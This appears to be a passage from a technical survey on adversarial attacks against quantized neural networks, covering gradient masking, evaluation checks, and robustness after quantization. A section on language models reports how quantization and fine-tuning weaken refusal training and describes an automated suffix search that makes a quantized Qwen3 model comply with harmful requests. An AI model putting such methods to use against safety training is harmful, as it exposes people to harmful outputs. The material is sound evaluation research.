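Without rounding, the slope would be 1 in both cases. If the activations were evenly spread, 5% of them would give an estimate of 20 and the rest would give 0, so the average would also be 1. Larger nudges also help. With $h = 0.2$, the two values are exactly one step apart, so they always round to neighbouring grid points and the estimate is always 1. This kind of attack's success on a quantized network therefore depends on the size of its nudges and how many estimates it averages.

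The usual solution is to use the straight-through estimator for the attack as well as for training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) generalised this into Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which replaces any operation that lacks useful gradients with a similar smooth function, but only in the backward pass. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the smooth function in both passes worked much less well against one defence in the paper and not at all against another.

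A straight-through gradient matches the quantizer's slope on average but is wrong almost everywhere, because it ignores where the midpoints between quantization levels lie. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) presents attacks designed for networks with 1-bit weights and activations. The method, based on integer programming, worked on small MNIST networks but was too slow for large ones.

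### Five attacks on the same networks

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* provides the clearest demonstration of masking. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre trained image classifiers with 1 to 4 bits, quantizing either the weights alone or both weights and activations, and always left the first and last layers at full precision. They attacked the same networks in five ways.

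Three of the attacks use gradients: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM, which is PGD without a random start), and Carlini-Wagner, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The other two estimate gradients from the network's outputs. ZOO nudges one pixel at a time, while SPSA nudges all the pixels at once in random directions. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with quantized weights and activations.

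| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| FGSM | 12 | 66 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| BIM | 7 | 66 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 11 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| SPSA | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 56 | 83 | 76 | 73 |

SPSA fools the 2-bit network on every image with changes of about 8/255. ZOO, which also needs only the network's outputs, lowers its accuracy by just four points, so testing with ZOO alone would make the network seem almost immune.

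The size of the nudges probably explains much of this gap. For a first-layer filter that sums 27 inputs with equal weights, nudging all of them at random typically moves the output about five times as far as nudging one, so more activations cross a midpoint. Bernhard and colleagues similarly suggest that ZOO gets stuck where the loss is flat or jumps, and that SPSA works better because it suits noisy functions.

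The few ZOO attacks that succeeded on the 2-bit network used much smaller perturbations than Carlini-Wagner's, with an average L2 size of 0.13 compared with 0.60. Bernhard and colleagues take this as evidence that ZOO estimates the gradient more accurately wherever the loss is smooth. A simpler explanation is that ZOO succeeded only on images that were already very close to a decision boundary.

The 1-bit network keeps 66% accuracy under both FGSM and BIM, so repeating the gradient step did not help the attacker. SPSA, which does not use the network's gradients, lowered accuracy to 16%. Carlini-Wagner lowered it to 11%, but that result is harder to compare because the attack has no fixed limit per pixel. The largest pixel change in its successful perturbations averaged 0.08, or about 20/255, twice as much as on the full-precision network. SPSA stayed near 8/255, so its 16% is the better upper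 bound on accuracy at that budget.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the evidence that the 1-bit network isn't robust is weaker. SPSA left it with 40% accuracy and the full-precision network with 1%. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the 1-bit network's accuracy to 6%, but with changes of about 0.1. These results don't rule out some real robustness at 8/255.

When only the weights were quantized, the masking disappeared. ZOO and SPSA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at every bit-width, and the gradient attacks worked about as well as at full precision. Rounding the weights does not turn the network's output into a step function of its input, so attacks can still use gradients and small changes to the input.

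### The claim that binarized networks are robust

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, proposed robustness as a third benefit of very low precision, after memory and speed. They trained networks on MNIST digits with hidden-layer weights and activations limited to −1 and +1. The table shows their largest networks under FGSM at a budget of 0.3, or about 77/255. For the last column, the attacker crafted the examples on a small substitute network that imitates the target.

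| Network | Clean accuracy | Direct FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9% | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 97.7% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with a learned scaling factor | 98.8% | 16% | 54% |

The other figures undermine the binary network's 78% as evidence of a strong defence. Adding a small learned scaling factor to the hidden layers eliminated the network's advantage under FGSM, even though it slightly improved clean accuracy. The transferred examples, which need no gradient from the target, reduced the plain binary network's accuracy by 59 points, compared with 20 for the direct attack.

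Galloway and colleagues themselves suspected gradient masking and traced part of it to the size of the network's raw class scores. In a smaller version of the plain binary network, these scores were about four times as large as in the other networks. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and large gaps between scores push those probabilities towards 0 and 1. If the correct class leads by 10, its probability is about 0.00005 below 1. If it leads by 40, the difference is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, and the probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point. The part of the gradient that would lower the correct class's score then becomes zero.

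Gradients can also be zero without quantization. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary classifiers trained on voting data. These classifiers often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1, and the paper traced the zero gradients to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

Galloway and colleagues also tried redrawing the binary weights of one layer at random every time the network ran. Against 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack, their smallest network of this kind kept 71% accuracy. The same network with fixed binary weights kept 7%, and nearly all the full-precision networks fell to zero. They explain that the attacker faces a different network at every step, so the steps point in inconsistent directions. After 1,000 steps, the random network's accuracy had dropped to 38%.

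Athalye and colleagues call these stochastic gradients and overcome them by averaging the gradient over many random draws. They didn't attack binarized networks, but they broke a related defence that randomly drops activations, reducing its accuracy to 0% at 8/255 with ten draws per step. The random binary network would probably fare badly too. Even after adversarial training, versions of it kept only 56% to 78% accuracy under transferred examples, while adversarially trained binary networks with fixed weights kept about 95%.

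The wider study by Athalye and colleagues covered nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, works much like quantization. It replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported that, without adversarial training, it gave 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed for the discrete inputs, with perturbations of up to 8/255. BPDA reduced that accuracy to 0%.

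With adversarial training added, the reported accuracy was 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, below the nearly 50% that adversarial training gives alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network trained on examples from the weaker attack and so never adapted to better ones. Combining adversarial training with quantization carries the same risk if the training attack follows a poor gradient.

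### When a transfer attack beats a direct one

Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, claimed that networks with quantized activations and adversarial training strongly resist attack. Their quantizer passes each activation through the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1, before rounding it. Lin and colleagues reproduced the approach on CIFAR-10 with a 2-bit ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples. They compared it with two similarly trained networks, one at full precision and one with 2-bit ReLU6 activations. For the transfer attack, they crafted examples on a separate adversarially trained VGG-16.

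| Network | Clean accuracy | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

Under direct attack, the tanh network is more than 20 points more accurate than the full-precision one. But its accuracy is also 9.46 points higher under direct PGD than under the transfer attack. A white-box attacker could submit the same transferred images, so a competent white-box attack should leave accuracy no higher than a transfer attack does. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples that existed for at least 9.46% of the test images.

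The network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 61.57%. It could be much lower, since the transfer attack may also have missed many examples. The result also removes the evidence that tanh quantization helps, because under the transferred attack the tanh network is four points less accurate than the full-precision one.

The ReLU6 network also has 2-bit activations, but its results are in the normal order. Lin and colleagues therefore attribute most of the masking to tanh rather than to rounding. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only about 0.01 at an input of 3, so a gradient that passes through two tanh activations with inputs of 3 shrinks by a factor of about 10,000. The straight-through estimator replaces the derivative of the rounding but not that of tanh.

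The attack used in training can also cause gradient masking. Lin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on FGSM examples and reported 94.18% accuracy under direct FGSM but 51.65% under transferred examples. When they added a random step before FGSM during training, direct FGSM lowered accuracy more than transferred examples did, as is normally the case.

### Rescaling the class scores

If large class scores spoil the gradient, an attacker can shrink them. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, built an attack on this idea. They multiply all the scores by a positive number $\beta$ before the softmax. This leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the network gives the same answer to every image, but it changes the gradient with respect to the image to

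$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \big(p(\beta) - y\big)^{T} \beta J.$$

Here $p(\beta)$ holds the class probabilities, $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $J$ describes how each score changes with each pixel. A large $\beta$ pushes $p(\beta)$ towards $y$, which makes the first factor vanish, while a very small $\beta$ makes $\beta J$ vanish.

Gupta and Ajanthan tried two ways of choosing $\beta$ between these extremes. The first sets $\beta$ so that $\beta J$ on average neither stretches nor shrinks a small change, while keeping the correct class's probability at least 0.01 below 1. For each image, the second searches for the value that makes the gradient most sensitive to changes in the pixels.

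The experiments used binary networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 20 steps for PGD. The rescaled results below use the first method, and the last column shows results for Square Attack, the random search attack from AutoAttack.

| Network | PGD | Rescaled PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.55% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 0.00% | 0.41% |
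| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57% | 0.03% | 21.45% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 0.04% | 0.00% | 2.25% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 0.00% | 1.98% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.01% | 16.67% |

Changing only the attack reduces the fully binary VGG-16's accuracy under attack from 78.01% to almost zero. Ordinary PGD with 20 random restarts still left the same network at 59.26%, and on ResNet-18 no PGD step size reduced the binary networks' accuracy to zero.

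These results seem to contradict those of Bernhard and colleagues, who found no masking when only the weights were quantized. The last layer probably explains the difference. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer, while Bernhard and colleagues kept the last one at full precision and measured almost the same spread of class scores as in the original network. Gupta and Ajanthan also found that ordinary PGD works on binary ImageNet networks that keep their first and last layers at full precision and rescale the layers in between. So masking has at least two separate causes. Rounded activations make the loss change in steps, and class scores can be badly scaled even when only the weights are quantized.

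Gupta and Ajanthan attribute the masking to vanishing gradients, but gradients of exactly zero can't be the whole explanation. In a sample of 500 images, the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations had essentially no zeros in its gradient, yet rescaling still reduced its accuracy from 8.57% to 0.03%. They tested only binary networks, though they expect the method to work at higher bit-widths if the same scaling problem occurs there.

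### Checks that expose masking

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masking, which other researchers have since adopted as a test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that a network may show none of these signs and still have misleading gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the items on its own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Failing one of these checks is therefore much more informative than passing it.

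A gradient-free attack such as SPSA or Square Attack is an easy first check. If it leaves lower accuracy than a gradient attack such as PGD, as SPSA did on the 1-bit network (16% against 66% for BIM), the gradient attack missed adversarial examples. If it leaves higher accuracy, the result shows little, because gradient-free attacks can also miss them. Square Attack left 21.45% accuracy on a binary network that rescaled PGD reduced to almost zero, and ZOO failed on networks that SPSA fooled on every image.

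A transfer attack that does more damage than a direct one also indicates masking, as with tanh quantization. Similar results from the two attacks suggest that masking is absent, especially if examples transfer in both directions. Rehman and Shafique found similar results at 8 bits. Examples crafted on the quantized EEGNet also worked on the original, leaving it with 22.92% accuracy, compared with 22.83% under direct attack.

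A failed transfer attack is harder to interpret. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on small devices, states that transferred attacks often succeed more against quantized targets than against the originals. But Bernhard and colleagues found that examples transferred poorly between precisions at 1 to 4 bits. At low bit-widths, a transfer attack may therefore fail only because the substitute model was a poor match for the target.

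Running an attack for more steps can show that it had not finished. If accuracy keeps falling, as it did from 71% to 38% for the random binary network, the original figure was too high. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack may have found everything it can, or the gradient may be useless. Gupta and Ajanthan found that extra PGD steps did not improve the attack on a binary ResNet-18, although adversarial examples existed for practically every image. An iterative attack that does no better than single-step FGSM is probably stuck, so it helps to compare the two.

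Another check is to raise the budget until the network has to fail. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero. If accuracy stays well above that, or rises as the budget grows, the attack is failing. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that an attack's success on a VGG-16 rose and fell as the budget grew. But the binary ResNet-18 passed this check while failing two others, a result Gupta and Ajanthan attribute to PGD's random starting step.

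An attack adapted to the quantizer takes the most work, because the attacker has to know why the ordinary attack might fail. The attacker can use a straight-through gradient if activations are rounded, rescale the class scores if they saturate, and average over many draws if the weights are random. A large drop in accuracy under the adapted attack means the ordinary attack was too weak to measure the network's robustness, while a very small drop makes it more likely that the robustness is real. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with binary weights, rescaling reduced accuracy only from 41.34% to 40.76%, although 40.76% is still an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy.

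## Robust training before quantization

Adversarial training gives a network robustness at a budget of 8/255, where an ordinary network has almost none. Whether that robustness survives quantization depends mostly on how the trained weights are then processed. Li and colleagues found that PTQ preserved the robustness of an adversarially trained network, while vanilla QAT starting from the same weights erased it. In other experiments, adversarially trained networks with 3-bit weights could barely classify even clean images.

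### Rounding a robust network

Li and colleagues quantized one adversarially trained ResNet20 by both methods. The table gives percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and under PGD at 8/255. The A32W32 row involves no rounding, so its QAT columns show only the effect of the extra training.

| Bit-width | PTQ, clean | PTQ, PGD | Vanilla QAT, clean | Vanilla QAT, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A32W32 | 77.06 | 46.43 | 90.93 | 0.00 |
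| A8W8 | 76.95 | 46.58 | 90.48 | 0.03 |
| A6W6 | 76.95 | 47.74 | 90.28 | 0.13 |
| A4W4 | 76.16 | 47.84 | 88.95 | 0.10 |

Neither method converged at 2 bits. PTQ involves no training, so for PTQ this presumably means that the rounded network was useless. PTQ from normally trained weights also failed at 2 bits, so the robust weights weren't the cause.

At 4 bits, PTQ lowered clean accuracy by 0.90 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 1.41 points. The increase is weak evidence of a real gain in robustness because it was measured with PGD alone, and rounded activations can interfere with PGD.

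In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) ran a narrower test with attacks better suited to rounding. They rounded the activations after a single block of layers in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, without retraining. A ResNet18 trained and attacked at 8/255 scored 48.77% before rounding and between 48.74% and 49.58% after rounding under BPDA, depending on the block. A Wide ResNet scored 53.72% before rounding and between 53.84% and 54.13% after.

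The results better support the claim that rounding one layer's activations does little harm to learned robustness than the claim that it adds robustness. Sridhar and colleagues recommend the rounding as a way to gain robustness, but the gains under BPDA are below one percentage point. A larger gain appeared only under a weaker test, which used examples transferred from the unrounded network. With rounding after the first convolution, the ResNet18 scored 51.00% on the transferred examples and 48.74% under BPDA.

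### Why small rounding errors leave robustness in place

An image withstands every attack within the budget if the correct class always keeps the highest score. Write $f_k$ for the score of class $k$. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the smallest lead to which an attacker can reduce the correct class is

$$M(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\Big[f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x+\delta)\Big],$$

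and the image is safe when $M(x)$ is positive.

Suppose quantization changes each class score by at most $\eta$ on $x$ and on every perturbed version of $x$ within the budget. The correct class can lose at most $\eta$ and a rival can gain at most $\eta$, so the smallest lead is still at least $M(x) - 2\eta$. If the smallest lead was 3, the network still classifies the image correctly as long as every score changes by less than 1.5. The bound covers every perturbation in the budget, including any designed for the quantized network.

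Only images whose smallest lead under attack is within $2\eta$ of zero can switch between safe and unsafe. Some switch in each direction, which is another reason robust accuracy might stay flat or rise slightly. But an image's smallest lead under attack is never larger than its lead when clean, so robust accuracy could in principle fall before clean accuracy does.

How far the scores move depends on the errors in each layer. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, split the change in a layer's output into three terms. With $W$ for the weights, $\Delta W$ for their rounding error, $x$ for the layer's clean input and $\Delta x$ for the attack's effect on that input,

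$$(W+\Delta W)(x+\Delta x) - Wx = W\Delta x + \Delta W x + \Delta W \Delta x.$$

Adversarial training limits the damage from $W\Delta x$, and rounding doesn't alter that term. Rounding adds two others, $\Delta W x$, which is present even without an attack, and $\Delta W \Delta x$. If the attack changes the layer's input by 10% and rounding changes the weights by 2%, $\Delta W \Delta x$ is about 0.2% of the output, assuming the layer scales all these changes about equally. Most of the harm from rounding therefore comes from an error that also affects clean images. When clean accuracy barely falls, as with PTQ at 4 bits, there is little reason to expect a large loss of robustness.

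### How clean fine-tuning erases robustness

Under vanilla QAT, the fine-tuning on clean images removes the robustness, not the rounding. After 60 epochs of this fine-tuning without rounding, the robust full-precision network had 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Its clean accuracy rose from 77.06% to 90.93%, close to the 92.24% of a normally trained network after the same fine-tuning. At 4 bits, the same process raised clean accuracy to 88.95% and left 0.10% accuracy under attack, which is ten of the 10,000 test images.

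A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a small colour image by a weight of size $m$ and adds the results. Suppose also that when the image belongs to the unit's class, each value is shifted by 0.01 on average in the direction of its weight's sign. On clean images, these shifts add $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times m \approx 31m$ to the correct score. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can subtract about $96m$.

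Under attack, the faint signals therefore lower the correct class's score by about $66m$, so adversarial training pushes $m$ towards zero. On clean images a larger $m$ only helps, so fine-tuning on them makes these weights larger again, which raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness. Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting. Training on a new objective overwrites what the network learned from an earlier one because the new loss does not reward keeping it.

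Further training doesn't have to make a network forget its robustness; that depends on the training objective. Li and colleagues ran 4-bit quantization-aware training from the same robust weights with two objectives. Robust accuracy was 48.48% after training on adversarial examples and 45.10% after training the network to imitate a robust teacher.

Li and colleagues report results only after all 60 epochs, so the robustness may have vanished early or declined slowly. The speed of the loss matters for newer PTQ methods that adjust the weights on a small calibration set. Their PTQ method does no fine-tuning, so its good result may not carry over to methods that do.

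### Collapse at 3 bits

Song and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adversarially trained networks are unusually vulnerable to quantization. They rounded the weights of trained networks, a four-layer network for MNIST and a 32-layer wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, to 3 bits on an evenly spaced grid and did not quantize the activations. They tested ordinary versions, adversarially trained versions, and versions retrained with feedback learning, which generates extra examples to move the class boundaries farther from the training images. The table gives percent accuracy, with PGD applied directly to each network.

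| Dataset and training | Clean, full precision | Clean, 3-bit | PGD, full precision | PGD, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.17 | 98.97 | 4.38 | 2.63 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.40 | 42.69 | 97.77 | 33.78 |
| MNIST, feedback learning | 99.17 | 98.99 | 39.92 | 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.00 | 47.92 | 2.20 | 11.10 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.27 | 19.84 | 66.80 | 17.90 |
| CIFAR-10, feedback learning | 93.77 | 90.14 | 4.00 | 5.90 |

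Song and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on clean accuracy. On MNIST, rounding lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 56 percentage points and the ordinary network's by 0.2. On CIFAR-10, it lowered them by 67 and 47 points, respectively, leaving the adversarially trained network at 19.84%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Accuracy under PGD collapsed too, but on CIFAR-10 about nine in ten of the images the 3-bit network still classified correctly stayed correct under attack. The network had lost its general ability to classify images, rather than robustness in particular. A network that gives much the same answer to every image is hard to attack but useless as a classifier, so the ordinary network's rise from 2.20% to 11.10% under PGD is little evidence of greater robustness.

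Song and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reshapes the boundaries between classes without making them robust to rounding. They used the Lipschitz constant of each layer's rounding error to measure how much error the layer could add. In the last layer of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this constant was above 2, higher than in the other two networks. In the other layers they examined, it was below 1 and lower than with feedback learning. If this measure explains the collapse, the last layer may cause much of it.

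Feedback learning largely solved the rounding problem but gave little protection against PGD on CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues therefore combined it with a nonlinear mapping of the weights in the last few layers, and the resulting 3-bit network reached 86.90% accuracy under PGD. They describe the mapping as a gradient masking method, and their results support this description, since the network's accuracy was 90.70% on strong FGSM examples crafted on the network itself but 51.69% on those transferred from another network. The mapping turns a weight of 0.01 into 0.23, so it may also enlarge the class scores and make the gradient vanish, as happened in some binary networks.

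### Choosing the grid layer by layer

A year later, *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (Song, Ranjan and Li, 2021) showed that much of the collapse was avoidable. Its method chooses a bit-width and either a linear or a logarithmic grid for each layer. A logarithmic grid has more levels near zero. With eight levels between −1 and 1, a linear grid might have positive levels at about 0.14, 0.43, 0.71 and 1, and a logarithmic one at 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

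The procedure starts each layer at 1 bit and adds bits until the rounded weights meet two conditions:

- Their Lipschitz constant is at most 10% above that of the original weights.
- The Lipschitz constant of the rounding error is at most 0.3, or 1.5 in layers where the original weights have a constant of 3 or more.

It runs this search once for each kind of grid and keeps the version with the smaller error constant. The engineer doesn't have to attack every candidate network. Song and colleagues found the thresholds by experiment and didn't try to prove they are the right ones.

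The table shows percent accuracy for the adversarially trained networks, on clean images and under direct PGD.

| Weights | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.4 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 46.8 |
| 3-bit linear | 42.7 | 40.2 | 19.8 | 17.7 |
| 3-bit logarithmic | 93.5 | 81.6 | 33.9 | 28.5 |
| Chosen by layer, 2 to 4 bits | 94.3 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 48.6 |

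The full-precision CIFAR-10 network scores 46.8% under PGD here but 66.8% in the 2020 paper, so the attacks differed in strength and only results within the same table can be compared. The layer-wise version scores 1.8 points higher than full precision, but this doesn't show that quantization added robustness, because on PGD examples crafted on another network it scored lower, at 75.7% against 80.6%.

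On MNIST, nearly all of the recovery came from switching to a logarithmic grid at the same bit-width. On CIFAR-10, that switch recovered only 14 points, and redistributing the bits across layers recovered another 48. The redistribution gave 4 bits to the first two layers and the last layer, 2 bits to nine layers in between, and 3 bits to the rest.

The Lipschitz constants only partly explain this improvement. Song and colleagues compared these constants across the CIFAR-10 layers where the layer-wise settings differ from uniform 3-bit logarithmic ones. The Lipschitz constant of the rounding error averaged 0.26 under both settings, but its standard deviation fell from 0.39 with the uniform settings to 0.13 with the layer-wise ones. The gain therefore probably came from fixing a few bad layers rather than reducing the error everywhere.

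### Bit-width or grid

Bit-width is the simplest explanation for the difference between these results and those of Li and colleagues. PTQ preserved robustness at 4 bits and above, the collapse came at 3 bits, and Li and colleagues give no 3-bit PTQ result that would contradict this. Rounding error grows quickly in this range. For bell-shaped weights on a linear grid that extends four standard deviations either side of zero, the typical rounding error is about 1% of a typical weight at 8 bits, 15% at 4 bits, 33% at 3 bits and roughly 75% at 2 bits. The argument that small weight changes preserve robustness is therefore weaker at lower bit-widths.

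The layer-wise CIFAR-10 network keeps 81.8% clean accuracy with an average of about 2.8 bits per layer, counting every layer equally, while the linear 3-bit version keeps 19.8%. A threshold between 3 and 4 bits can't explain these results, because the layer-wise network works below it.

The two studies also differ in which network lost more accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiments, PTQ to 4 bits reduced the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 4.24 points and the robust network's by only 0.90. In Song and colleagues' 3-bit experiments, the robust network lost more than the ordinary one. Using fewer bits would explain why both networks lost more accuracy, but not why the robust network lost less than the ordinary one in the first study and more in the second.

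The grid is a more likely explanation. Like a logarithmic grid, the PWLQ grid that Li and colleagues used is densest where most weights lie. If adversarial training leaves a few very large weights in some layers, a linear grid wide enough to cover them is too coarse for the rest. That would explain both the collapse and the recovery, but neither the 2020 nor the 2021 results include a direct measurement of such outliers. The studies also used different networks, and Li and colleagues rounded activations as well as weights. Testing PWLQ and a linear grid at both 3 and 4 bits on the same robust network would separate the effect of the grid from that of the bit width.

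### Safety training in language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and many users then quantize those models to run them on cheaper hardware. As with robust initialisation, this training happens before quantization.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized variants made with four PTQ and two QAT methods, and found that both PTQ and QAT can weaken safety. An earlier version of the study gives detailed PTQ results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had safety training, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which the study describes as unaligned. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to 1,067 provocative questions. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of human raters 92% of the time.

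| PTQ method and bits per weight | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None, 16-bit | 93.06 | 84.82 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.25 | 76.38 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.50 | 83.13 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.44 | 79.48 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.03 | 77.88 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.25 | 70.10 |

Bit-width is a poor predictor of safety here too. Llama gave a higher share of safe answers with 2-bit AQLM than with 4-bit QUIP#, and QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. A version of Llama with its refusals deliberately disabled gave 63.26% safe answers, well below any of the quantized versions.

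Quantization reduces the share of safe answers partly because it makes the model less competent. When human experts rated the 2-bit QUIP# version of Llama, safe answers fell from 90.59% to 78.81%. About half of the difference was unsafe answers, and nearly all the rest was gibberish or repeated text. The questions were fixed in advance, so the results measure typical behaviour and not what a determined attacker could achieve.

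Fine-tuning during quantization can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests. The original model complied with 0.3% of them. After QAT with ten harmless examples, it complied with 15.1% at 8 bits and 16.9% at 4 bits. When the ten examples instead showed compliance with harmful requests, the 4-bit model complied with 71.2%.

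The small difference between 8 and 4 bits suggests that fine-tuning did more damage than rounding, as it did in the image classifiers. But the comparison lacks the control that Li and colleagues used to establish this, a full-precision model fine-tuned on the same examples. Rounding alone also did some harm. AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, raised compliance from 29.8% to 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits, in a harsher test that varied how the model sampled its words.

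The 4-bit Llama results from Chen and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that QAT generally preserves more safety than PTQ. Among the methods tested in the same way, with harmless data, one QAT method did best (16.9%), a PTQ method with fine-tuning came close (18.5%), and QLoRA, also a QAT method, did worst (42.3%). The AWQ figure of 42.4% comes from a harsher test, so it isn't comparable with these.

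### An attack aimed at the quantized model

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) looked for text that would make a quantized model comply with harmful requests while the original still refused. It compared the 16-bit original of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version that had 4-bit weights. An automated search on 24 requests produced one suffix to add to any request. The table shows how often each model complied with 426 other harmful requests, according to a language model trained to judge compliance.

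| Model | Without suffix | With suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 35.92% | 32.63% |
| 4-bit weights | 44.13% | 46.24% |
| Difference | 8.22 points | 13.62 points |

The original model refused some requests that the quantized model complied with. On average, though, the gap between them widened mainly because the original refused more. The 4-bit model complied with only nine more requests than before, which could be chance. Its compliance was 80.05% under a cruder judge that looked only for refusal phrases. Many replies therefore sounded compliant without providing what was requested.

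The 4-bit model's higher compliance without any suffix is more worrying, but it depends on the quantization method. In a separate test with 300 requests and a different judge, the original model complied with 14.67% of requests, the 4-bit version with 19.00% and a version quantized with AWQ with 11.00%. A smaller Qwen3 model's compliance rose from 56.67% to 77.56% at 4 bits, but 42% of its replies had become incoherent, so the increase is hard to interpret.

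Agnihotri and colleagues tested only the Qwen3 family, didn't repeat their benchmarks with different random seeds, and reported no confidence intervals. They also didn't search for suffixes that work only on the original model. Any two slightly different models will disagree on some borderline requests, so finding suffixes that work only on the quantized model doesn't show that it is weaker overall.

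### Where the analogy with images stops

Adversarial training for image classifiers limits how much an attack can change each pixel, for example to 8/255, and trains the network on the worst perturbations found within that limit. Text has no agreed equivalent of this limit, and a suffix added to a prompt can change the meaning of the request. Safety training usually uses examples and human feedback to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, without necessarily searching for the worst possible prompt. A model that refuses 99.7% of a fixed set of harmful requests may therefore have had little robustness to attack before quantization.

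The argument from margins also applies less well to language models than to image classifiers. An image classifier gives one answer, and a small enough change in its scores can't alter that answer if the correct class has a clear lead. A language model chooses each word partly based on the words it has already produced, so a rounding error that changes one close choice early in a reply can change the rest of the reply, even if most of the later choices would otherwise have had a clear winner.

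## Adversarial training during quantization-aware training

Quantization-aware training can also include adversarial attacks, so that the network learns to resist perturbations while computing with rounded numbers. Li and colleagues found that this preserves the robustness that fine-tuning on clean data removes. But at 4 bits, it scored barely higher than PTQ from the same robust weights, which needs no further training. Adversarial QAT is more useful at very low bit-widths, where rounding a finished network can ruin it.

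### One batch, step by step

As in ordinary QAT, the training program stores full-precision weights $w$. With a method such as PACT, it also learns an upper clipping limit $c$ for each layer's activations. For a batch of images $x$ with labels $y$, it works as follows:

1. It rounds a copy of the stored weights, $\hat{w} = Q(w)$, and leaves the originals alone.
2. It starts from a zero or random perturbation $\delta$, runs the quantized network on $x+\delta$, and uses the STE to pass the gradient of the loss back to the image. It then moves every pixel by a step $\alpha$ and clips the total change to the budget:
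$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\hat{w}, c, x+\delta, y)\big)\Big).$$
PGD-7 does this seven times, with the weights fixed.
3. It runs the quantized network on the finished adversarial images and computes the loss.
4. It updates the stored weights and the clipping limits, with learning rate $\eta$:
$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{w}}, \qquad c \leftarrow c - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}.$$

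*2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm of this form with seven PGD steps, but the algorithm also picks a bit-width at random for every batch.

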